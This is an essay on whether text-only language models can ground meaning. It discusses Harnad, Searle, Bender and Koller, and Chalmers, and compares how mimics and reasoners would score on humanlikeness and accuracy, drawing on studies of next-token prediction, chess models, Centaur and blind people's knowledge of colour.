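If typed conversation can't establish grounding, a tester needs something stricter. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges Turing tests on a ladder.

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of what people can do |
| T2 | Everything people can do in words, as a lifelong pen pal |
| T3 | The same, plus everything people can do with their bodies in the world |
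| T4 | The same, plus the inner workings of a person |
| T5 | A person in every respect that anyone can observe |

Harnad thinks cognitive science should aim for T3, because T2 doesn't test interaction with the physical world, and T4 and T5 require a system to resemble humans more closely than is necessary to explain thinking.

A model needs more than image input to pass T3, the robotic version of the Turing test. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad writes that grounding takes action as well as sensing, because the system has to learn by trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. A model that can label a photograph of a lemon but can't handle lemons doesn't meet this requirement.

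T3 is a very high bar, though. A woman paralysed from birth couldn't do everything people do with their bodies, but nobody would conclude that her words were meaningless. Harnad could reply that she sees and hears, and that this is enough to ground her first thousand words. But then meaning requires far less than T3, and it is hard to say how much less.

### Searle's room, with and without a robot

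In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he matches the shapes as the rules tell him to and passes out answers that a native speaker would find perfectly normal. He concludes that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either:

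1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run it and still not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

Critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Harnad considers this answer decisive in the French-language post *L'argument de La Chambre Chinoise de Searle*. It seems less than decisive, because a man who had memorised millions of rules might be running a second mind that he has no access to. His honest report that he doesn't understand Chinese would then be true only of the first mind.

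The robot reply is more relevant to the senses. Its supporters say that the program's symbols will have meaning if the program is put in a robot with cameras to see lemons and hands to pick them up. Searle answered that the cameras would just send more symbols into the room, and that some of the symbols he passed out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough.

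Unlike Searle, Harnad thinks the Chinese room refutes only the view that thinking is nothing but computation. He thinks it leaves open whether a robot that interacts with real things could acquire meanings that a man locked in a room cannot. This seems right, since Searle can follow a program's rules but can't do a camera's job that way.

If Searle is right about the robot, his argument gives us no reason to rank a multimodal model above a text-only one, because both receive numbers and process them by rule. He assumes a system that already passes the Turing test and argues that it still lacks the experience of understanding, so no typed question could reveal what is missing.

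### An octopus and a bear

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that the responses of a system that learned only from text would eventually show that it didn't understand what the words meant.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

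The octopus, posing as B, handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in response to similarly worded messages. A may well be satisfied with this reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus is unable to help her.

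Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to get across, which they call a communicative intent. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. Their argument is then:

1. Communicative intents are about things outside language.
2. A system that trains on text alone sees the expressions and never the intents.
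3. The expressions don't contain enough information to recover the intents.
4. So the system cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which responded "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. They have read far more than two islanders' small talk, including a great deal about bears, sticks and rope. An octopus that had read the same material could work out that sticks tied together make a heavier club, even if it would not recognise a bear when it saw one.

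Bender and Koller considered the objection that more text might be enough. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But memorising isn't the only way to learn, since a child who has learned to add can add numbers she has never seen.

Bender and Koller make a concession that seems to weaken the third premise further. They argue that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could get some meaning from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and they count the tests as partial grounding. Ordinary writing is full of similar pairs, such as the action and result in "I dropped the glass and it smashed".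 If unit tests provide some grounding, it's hard to see why sentences like this provide none.

The story also runs together two kinds of sensory knowledge. The octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, which is a skill, and no amount of text would give it that. Its useless advice about the bear comes from not knowing facts about sticks and bears, and people write such facts down. (An octopus, incidentally, has good eyes and eight sensitive arms. It isn't short of senses, only of any link between them and English.)

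### Meaning from relations, or from history

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. They reject the assumption that meaning has to be a link to things. On this view, a language model's internal states can have meaning without sensory input because they can relate to each other in the same way.

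The view that meaning lies in the relations among concepts works well for a chess bishop. Someone who knows how the bishop moves, what it can capture and roughly what it is worth knows what a bishop is, even if they have never held one. The view works less well for "lemon", whose relations lead to "sour" and "yellow", and from there to more words. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference and truth conditions. This raises another problem, because if the meaning of "lemons are sour" lay entirely in relations among concepts, it would be unclear what lemons had to do with whether the sentence was true.

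Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models calculate with could refer to anything. Their abstract, which Harnad quotes in *Vector Grounding?*, distinguishes five things that people call grounding and picks out reference as the one that matters here. They argue that some language models achieve reference through their causal history, especially models that developers have trained further on people's judgements of their answers. For example, if people rating answers know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and mark down "Sydney", that fact helps to shape the model's vectors. Mollo and Millière conclude that a system needs neither images nor a body for its words to refer, and that having them would not guarantee reference.

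Harnad replies that by grounding he means the ability to recognise and handle things, which no training on text can provide. He also remarks, after skimming the paper, that Mollo and Millière seem to mean something else by the word. He is probably right, since they mean a causal link and he means a skill. People often have the link without the skill. For example, many people can talk about elms, and mean elms, without being able to tell one from a beech. Harnad would say that they manage this because they have grounded other words themselves. But if Mollo and Millière are right, a text-only system that states facts about lemons is really talking about lemons, even if it can't recognise or handle one.

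### A thinker with no senses at all

The philosopher David Chalmers criticizes a simpler argument that he finds behind many of these worries. It holds that language models have no senses, that genuine thought requires senses, and that language models therefore don't think. Chalmers rejects the second premise by describing a "pure thinker", which has never had senses and has no mental images.

Chalmers's pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses, resembles a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in air, with his sight veiled and his limbs spread so that they don't touch, and thought this man would still be sure that he existed. Unlike the pure thinker, the floating man has eyes, though he can't use them. Chalmers suggests that a pure thinker might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one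 is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a being without contradiction, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't.

He considers several candidates for the hidden reason. One is the theory that sensory experience forms part of every concept. He finds this plausible for some concepts, such as red, but much less plausible for the concept of two. The other candidates, which tie thought to the environment, the body or action, have the same problem, since each is plausible for some thoughts but doubtful as a claim about all thought.

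Chalmers doubts that a pure thinker could fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, or what it is to dance. The ability to read and write would let it think about much more, including Barack Obama, whom most people also came to think about through reading. But it would still understand red only through other people's descriptions.

Chalmers admits that his quick arguments are far from conclusive, and he doesn't claim that language models actually think. He also imagines a thinker that already has its concepts, whereas Harnad asks how a learner could ever get them from text. Such a thinker might be possible even if no amount of reading would produce one. Still, if Chalmers is right, a lack of senses is not by itself a reason to deny that a system thinks, though it is a reason to expect gaps, mainly where a concept depends on experience.

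### What Mary could type

A thought experiment helps show whether a test could find those gaps. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. She then leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns something new, what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts therefore leave something out.

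David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities but no new facts when she first sees red. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. If they are right, someone who lacks an experience also lacks an ability, and a tester could check for that ability by showing Mary unlabelled patches of red and green. A typed test could not check for it this way because it would replace the patches with words, which Mary could already use well before she saw red.

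Chalmers asks whether Mary could answer any new questions after leaving her black-and-white room. He thinks an ordinary human scientist might, since some questions about colour would become easier. He doubts that an ideal reasoner would, because she could have worked out every answer while still in the room, so leaving would at most make her quicker.

Anyone who has drunk Coca-Cola can immediately answer French's question about how a mouthful of it feels. An ideal Mary who had never tasted it could also predict what drinkers would answer, though presumably only after long study of the nerves of the tongue. Language models have never tasted it and lack Mary's complete physical knowledge and ideal reasoning, but they have read an enormous number of remarks by people who drink it. On a typed test, a missing experience will therefore show only where people haven't written the answer down and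 the system can't work it out from what they did write.

Harnad, in *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023), objects to using Mary as a stand-in for ChatGPT. Mary sees black, white and grey, so she has grounded words from which to build her theory of colour. With words like "horse", "horn" and "vanish", she could even understand a "peekaboo unicorn", which disappears whenever anyone tries to observe it. ChatGPT, he says, has no grounded words. This lack matters a great deal for what ChatGPT's answers mean to it, but doesn't show which answers will be wrong.

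### Compressed world or crib notes?

By 2026 text-trained systems could do so much that some researchers had begun to cite their success as evidence of the power of language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a vocabulary contains distinctions that took many generations to work out. Nearly everyone can learn number words, for example, though very few people could invent them. A system that has to predict what people will write next benefits from learning the structure behind their writing, including how things look and what causes what. The three researchers conclude that a powerful enough learner gets "a compressed model of the world" from language.

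The argument draws on studies of people who lack some or all language. Adults without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count. Deaf children who have had no exposure to sign language struggle to work out what other people believe. Some people whose language was damaged by a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are similar in colour.

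All these people could see or touch the world, so the studies show how minds with senses perform without language. A text-only system has language but no senses. Lupyan and colleagues also predict that an AI trained without language would manage the kinds of intelligence that animals have but struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's thoughts. That experiment would also remove language and keep the senses. Their argument that a system can achieve a lot with language alone is based mostly on what language models have already done. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that intelligence involves far more than language, and cites young children as evidence. The two views are partly compatible, since children may get from the world some of what a language model gets from text.

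Harnad accepts that the models perform well, but in his 2025 post he says that they pass T2 by cheating, using a superhuman supply of crib notes from people whose words are grounded. He repeats the charge in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), a conversation with ChatGPT and Claude, and adds that evolution gave us no protection against this kind of cheating, since until now anything that could hold a conversation was a person.

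"Cheating" is a fair word for repeating an answer somebody has already written, but not for correctly answering a question that nobody has written about, because there is no answer to copy. Harnad says that models recombine patterns from human sentences, but so does a student who uses her textbook to solve a new problem. He would say that the student understands the textbook and the model doesn't. He may be right, but a marker who saw only the two answers would have no grounds for giving them different marks.

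### The same view of meaning, different predictions

Harnad agrees with Bender and Koller that text alone can't supply meaning. But Bender and Koller expected a text-only system to fail a sensitive enough test, while Harnad thinks language models already pass the typed Turing test. Accepting their shared view is therefore not enough to predict whether a text-only system will pass.

Argument is a reasonable way to decide whether meaning requires grounding, because much of the answer depends on what we should count as meaning. A test score depends on other things, such as what the training text contains, how much the system can work out from it and which questions the tester chooses. Chalmers too uses test results when he asks whether senses would make a language model better at thinking. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also took images usually scored about the same on standardised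 exams, including law exams.

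## How a perfect mimic and an able reasoner would score

A test score also depends on whether the tester marks answers for being right or for being like people's answers.

### Two scores for the same answers

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Scoring humanlikeness is more complicated, because people disagree with each other. Suppose the tester puts a question to a large number of people, and puts it to the machine many times. Let *h*(*a*) be the share of people who give answer *a*, and *m*(*a*) the share of the time that the machine gives it. A standard measure of the gap is

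distance = ½ × Σ | *h*(*a*) − *m*(*a*) |

where the sum runs over every answer that anyone gives. The distance is 0 if the machine gives each answer exactly as often as people do, and 1 if it never gives an answer that any person gives.

Here are three questions to try this on:

- What is 48,203,917 × 76,510,384? (Pencil and paper allowed.)
- Every glazier in a village keeps bees, and some of the village's beekeepers are left-handed. Must at least one glazier be left-handed?
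- From 0 to 10, how unpleasant does a wet wool jumper feel against bare skin?

The human results below are made up for illustration. Thirty per cent of people get the multiplication right, 20 per cent give up, and 50 per cent give wrong answers, nearly all different. On the glazier question, 60 per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no. The correct answer is no, because the left-handed beekeepers might all be bakers. The ratings for wool vary a lot, and a fifth of people choose the most common one.

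Three systems take the test. The first mimics the average person, giving each answer as often as people in general do. The second can also imitate experts, who answer the first two questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. The third is a text-only reasoner that tries to work out the truth and doesn't imitate anybody.

| Question | Mimic of the average person | Mimic imitating an expert | Text-only reasoner |
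|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Usually a wrong number or "I give up". Accuracy 0.3, distance 0 | Nearly always the right product. Accuracy 0.95, distance 0.65 | The right product every time. Accuracy 1, distance 0.7 |
| Glaziers | "Yes" six times in ten. Accuracy 0.4, distance 0 | Nearly always "no". Accuracy 0.95, distance 0.55 | "No" every time. Accuracy 1, distance 0.6 |
| Wet wool | Ratings that vary as people's do. Distance 0 | The ratings of, say, shepherds. Distance probably small | One estimate based on reading, the same every time. Distance at least 0.8 |

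On the multiplication and glazier questions, the reasoner makes no mistakes, which makes it the least humanlike system and gives it the worst distance score. The expert mimic is almost as accurate, so a tester would need many questions to tell the two apart by their accuracy scores.

The table gives no accuracy for wet wool because the only answer key is what people say. A tester could treat the average rating as correct, but accuracy would then be another measure of resemblance to people. The reasoner's distance of 0.8 is a bit unfair to it, because it always gives the same rating. Even if that rating is the most popular one, four fifths of people chose something else.

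### French's judging rule in numbers

French's rule favours the player closer to the average ratings. Some arithmetic shows how strange this rule becomes when one player is a very good mimic.

Suppose that people's ratings on each question have a standard deviation of 2 points around the average, and that the judge measures closeness to the average by adding up the squared gaps. A person's expected squared gap on one question is 2² = 4, so over 50 questions she should total about 200. Suppose also that the machine's gap is the same on every question.

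| Machine's gap on each question | Machine's total | How often the judge calls it the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always |
| 1.5 | 50 × 2.25 = 112.5 | About 199 times in 200 |
| 2 | 50 × 4 = 200 | About half the time |
| 2.5 | 50 × 6.25 = 312.5 | About 1 time in 150 |

A difference of one point per question is enough to change a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. The last column assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that a person's gap on one question is independent of her gap on the next. But someone who can't stand wet wool probably dislikes damp towels too, so real people's totals would vary more and the results would be less lopsided.

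The machine with a gap of 1.5 beats real people by being too typical. (Judges of actual conversations have also picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over real people, though not by this rule.)

The judge could also catch the machine by checking the spread of its answers. On the same assumptions, 95 per cent of people would total between about 130 and 285, so 112.5 is suspiciously low. The individual gaps are even stronger evidence. A person would typically land within a point of the average on about 19 of the 50 questions and miss by more than 4 points on two or three, but this machine does neither.

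A better mimic would draw each rating at random from the spread of human ratings. Its total would then be about 200, like anyone else's, and even French's original rule would pick it only about half the time. But if it drew each rating separately, it might rate wet jumpers as very pleasant and damp towels as very unpleasant, and a careful judge could notice the inconsistency. To pass that check, the mimic would have to give ratings that could believably come from one person, which is harder than matching the spread across many people.

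### Is a mimic limited to what people can do?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a system trained to imitate people can be more able than the people it imitates. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and then asks whether the difficulty of this job stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

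Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Somewhere online there is probably a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that has seen "8633" and must predict "89" has to find the factors, and for large enough primes nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment reports results she already has, but a model predicting her paper has to guess how the experiment came out.

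A mimic can also make someone's mistakes without being as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky gives the example of an actress who knows you so well that she can predict which errors you'll make and reproduce them on stage.

His actress shows what is odd about the first column of the table. To give the right product 30 per cent of the time on a multiplication nobody has done before, the mimic of the average person must be able to work it out. It gives a wrong answer the other 70 per cent of the time because people do. A tester who saw only its accuracy of 0.3 would conclude it was bad at arithmetic.

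Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as people do. In a reply under Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human, but asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would say or *by* predicting it.

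Christiano suggests asking the model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then to predict what a person would write while thinking the same story through step by step. If it does better the second way, some of its ability comes from copying the steps people use, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He thought each method would be better in some respects, since models also have a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack.

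He also thought calling the task hard meant little when the models are nowhere near doing it perfectly. In a version of rock paper scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But anybody can win a third of the games by choosing at random, so a machine that did the same would not be impressive.

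Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected under the same post that the comparison with being human doesn't work, because brains also predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting all text perfectly. (Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel with the brain.) Brains and models both have limited resources, so each has to put its effort where it reduces errors most, which Kulveit calls a problem of cognitive economy.

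On this view, how a model handles a human error depends on whether the error is systematic or random. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that produces it. Random errors are as unpredictable as lottery numbers, so a sensibly designed system won't use resources trying to predict them. This makes the perfect mimic in my table a less reliable guide to real mimics. Long multiplications make up a tiny part of what people write, so a real predictor with limited resources might just produce a number of about the right size.

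In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one participant defended a narrower claim, that training a model to predict text keeps rewarding improvement after the model reaches human ability. Kulveit did not dispute this claim, but objected to the reasoning in the post. The claim seems clearly right, and it is enough to refute the idea that human ability is a cap, though it leaves open how far above human ability any actual model will get.

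More intelligence doesn't make up for missing information. It would help a model factor 8633, since the number is all the model needs, but it wouldn't help much in predicting how one stranger will rate a wet jumper, because nothing in the question determines the rating.

### People against models at guessing the next word

By the time of this argument, researchers had already measured how well people predict the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, built an online game in which players worked through a passage from the web, guessing each token and then seeing the right one before moving on to the next. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model from 2020, got 56 per cent. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller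 than GPT-3.

Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

People can't write out a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, as a model does, so in a second game the researchers showed 54 people two candidate tokens at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate people's perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means being as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. People had a higher (worse) estimated perplexity than GPT-2 small, though Shlegeris and colleagues say this was probably partly because people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

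GPT-2 small was better than people at predicting text but much worse at writing it, and could hardly produce a sensible page. The researchers' explanation is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the continuations somebody might have written. Knowing a huge number of names and facts also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this wider knowledge may account for some of the models' advantage, and that a system can predict very well and still plan poorly.

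Language models became superhuman mimics, at least token by token, well before they reached human-level ability. The models that show this are old by the field's standards, and one like GPT-2 small is clearly less able than a person.

### Outplaying the players

Chess is a good test of whether a mimic can beat its sources, because players have ratings. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky imagined a future GPT trained only on games between people. The commenter argued that it would learn to play as people do and would lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program designed to win. Another commenter answered that written records don't always present events in order. If the winner appears before the moves, a good enough predictor could start from "White wins" and fill in moves better than any that people play.

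In a simpler experiment, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to a set cutoff. They did not show the models a board, tell them the rules or reward them for winning. Models trained with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers turned down a setting called temperature.

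At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move as often as it predicts a player would. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Players in a given position might find the one good move 40 per cent of the time and make each of six blunders 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the mimic also finds the good move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the good move has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the six blunders have a combined weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the mimic plays the good move 0.16/0.22 = 73 per cent of the time. Near zero, it plays the good move almost every time.

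The model therefore acts like a vote among the players, who mostly agree on the good moves but blunder in different ways, so the blunders are outvoted. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified setting, plain imitation at a temperature of 1 can't outscore the best player. At that temperature, the model's choices are an average of the players' choices, so its expected score is the average of theirs.

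Voting removes errors only if people make different ones, as the two questions in the table that have correct answers show. On the multiplication question, only 30 per cent of people were right, but no wrong answer was nearly as common. Always giving the most common answer would therefore raise a mimic's accuracy from 30 per cent to 100. On the glaziers question, 60 per cent of people made the same mistake, so the same strategy would lower the mimic's accuracy from 40 per cent to zero.

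A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't outplay them, perhaps for a similar reason. The researchers found less variety in the moves of the stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player with slips. They also say that their models only removed errors, and that the result isn't evidence that a mimic can find solutions that human experts couldn't.

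A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two other ways for a mimic to surpass its sources. First, lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model that predicts text about law will mostly learn to answer as lawyers do. This can help even where most non-experts share a misconception, as with the glaziers. Second, a model may combine facts that no single person knew all of, as a lawyer and a cryptographer can when they work on a case together.

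To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who wrote about it. In the voting test, each expert had 20 per cent of the facts right. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at low temperature.

Sensory knowledge should also benefit from voting and expertise. One reviewer's odd remark about a jumper is outweighed by thousands of others, and people who knit probably write about wet wool more than people who don't. But voting can't recover what nearly everybody leaves out because it seems too obvious to mention.

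### Centaur, a model trained to choose as people do

Most language models learn to mimic people as a by-product of predicting text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to build a mimic on purpose. They created Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made over 10 million choices.

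Centaur receives the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then predicts her next choice. The penalty is the −ln *p* used in ordinary training, applied only to the choices. For participants it had not trained on, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the tasks. Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. It also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment missing from its training, including one on logical reasoning.

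The researchers also looked at the spread of responses, as French's judge should have done. In a game where some people plan ahead, some repeat choices that were rewarded and some do a bit of both, Centaur's simulated players showed the same mixture. In another test, Centaur predicted moves in economic games, and got 64 per cent right for people and 35 per cent for an artificial player. Binz and colleagues counted the 35 per cent in its favour because people had struggled with the artificial player too, though it would have counted against Centaur in a test of accuracy.

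Critics soon found that Centaur can do things no person can. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it lists of digits to remember. People usually manage about seven, but Centaur could recall up to 256, *Science* (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Bowers also got it to give reaction times of 1 millisecond, far too short for a signal to travel from a person's eye to their finger. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur either recalled a list perfectly or lost all of it, whereas people typically drop a digit or swap two.

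Centaur managed 256 digits because, as *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* explains, a language model's input stays available to it while it answers. It was like a person taking a memory test with the list still on the table. Centaur's training data included descriptions of people forgetting and records of them doing so, but the training was not thorough enough for it to imitate forgetting on lists longer than the ones it had seen.

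In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) conclude that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Some of their tests used absurd instructions, such as telling Centaur that it had a perfect memory, but these are still fair tests of a mimic. A person given the same instructions would still forget, so a perfect mimic would reproduce that forgetting.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a different weakness. A program can predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones without being able to behave like her when it has none of her choices to follow. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until they swap halfway through. A program that always predicts that a person will repeat her last choice will be right most of the time, since people mostly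 stay with the machine that is paying. If the program played by itself, it would never switch machines, even after the swap.

Centaur had some of this trouble. It predicted the choices in such a game better than Llama did, though those choices came from a standard model of learning, not from real people. When it played by itself, it adapted less after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Unlike people, it also didn't explore more when it had more turns left, although Binz and colleagues had found that its total winnings in that task were close to people's. In a card-sorting test that it hadn't trained on, it made many more errors than people did.

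In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to press J every time. Centaur largely didn't follow this instruction and still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat those models on two of the four tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice, and doesn't really understand the instructions.

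This seems too harsh a criticism of a mimic. Centaur was given the record of a participant who plainly wasn't pressing J every time, so the best prediction was that she would continue as before. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than without them, so it made some use of them. But the experiment does show that predicting choices well is weak evidence of understanding the task.

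Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that a system works the way people do. Both are fair points about psychology, but a mimic only has to reproduce people's behaviour, which Centaur doesn't always do.

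Centaur also provides little evidence about the senses. Binz and colleagues included only experiments that they could put into words without losing much, which would rule out an experiment in which people feel fabrics in a bag. They acknowledge that this criterion biases the selection.

### Training models to be right

The chess models and GPT-3 learned only by predicting what came next. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, which changes a model's place in the table. Suppose a model starts as a perfect mimic of the average person and gives the right product 30 per cent of the time. If developers reward correct products until the model is always right, its accuracy rises from 0.3 to 1 and its distance from people rises from 0 to 0.7.

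This kind of reward requires checkable answers. A program can check a multiplication or the solution to a logic puzzle, but not a description of how a wet jumper feels. For that, developers have to rely on what people have written and which answers people prefer. A current model is therefore likely to resemble the reasoner on the multiplication and glaziers questions, but still resemble a mimic on the wool question.

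## What people who lack a sense know about it

People born blind know a lot about colour. They must have learned most of it from what other people say and write, because colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing. They are as intelligent as anyone else, so when they answer a question about colour differently from sighted people, nobody attributes the difference to poor reasoning. A tester can't rule that out so easily in a text-only system, which makes blind people a useful comparison.

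Blind people can know more about colour than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour, and suggested that someone who had heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that "yellow" described how the petals feel. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported that a blind four-year-old, Kelli, already knew that only eyes can detect colour. They also asked a blind adult to define verbs of seeing. In *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye*, Bedny and colleagues (2019) recount that she defined "notice" partly by remarking that you could sit on a rocking chair and not notice its colour.

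Bedny and colleagues asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people to judge how similar verbs were in meaning. For words such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle", the two groups' judgements correlated at 0.90.

### Hippos with fur

The appearance of animals is harder to learn from words than the meaning of "sparkle". Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind, 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour. The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile.

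They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles. The measure is the chance that two words picked at random from the descriptions are the same, so a higher number means people agree more on what to call things.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Agreement in sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
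| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Sighted people consistently put white animals (polar bear, sheep, swan) in one pile and pink animals (pig, flamingo) in another. The blind group's sorting showed no such piles.

Many of the blind participants' mistakes were sensible. Half the blind participants said hippos have fur and 45 per cent said rhinos do, while nearly all the sighted participants said both have skin. Most mammals have fur, so this is a good guess for anyone who knows that a hippo is a mammal but has never seen one. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

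The blind participants did better on sharks. Fifty-five per cent of them said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of sighted people, most of whom said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Under French's judging rule, a tester would score people by how closely they matched the sighted majority, so the blind participants who said scales would lose marks for a correct answer.

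### White elephants

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people find easiest to describe. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is pink.

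Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, pointed out that people may rarely mention something even when it is easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours applied to the same 30 animals. Only 25 per cent of the mentions gave the animal's typical colour, and for 23 of the animals the most frequent colour was an untypical one. People talk about white elephants but don't need to tell a sighted listener that an elephant is grey. A blind person or a language model learning only from film dialogue would therefore have trouble learning the typical colours. But most models are also trained on encyclopedias, which usually include them.

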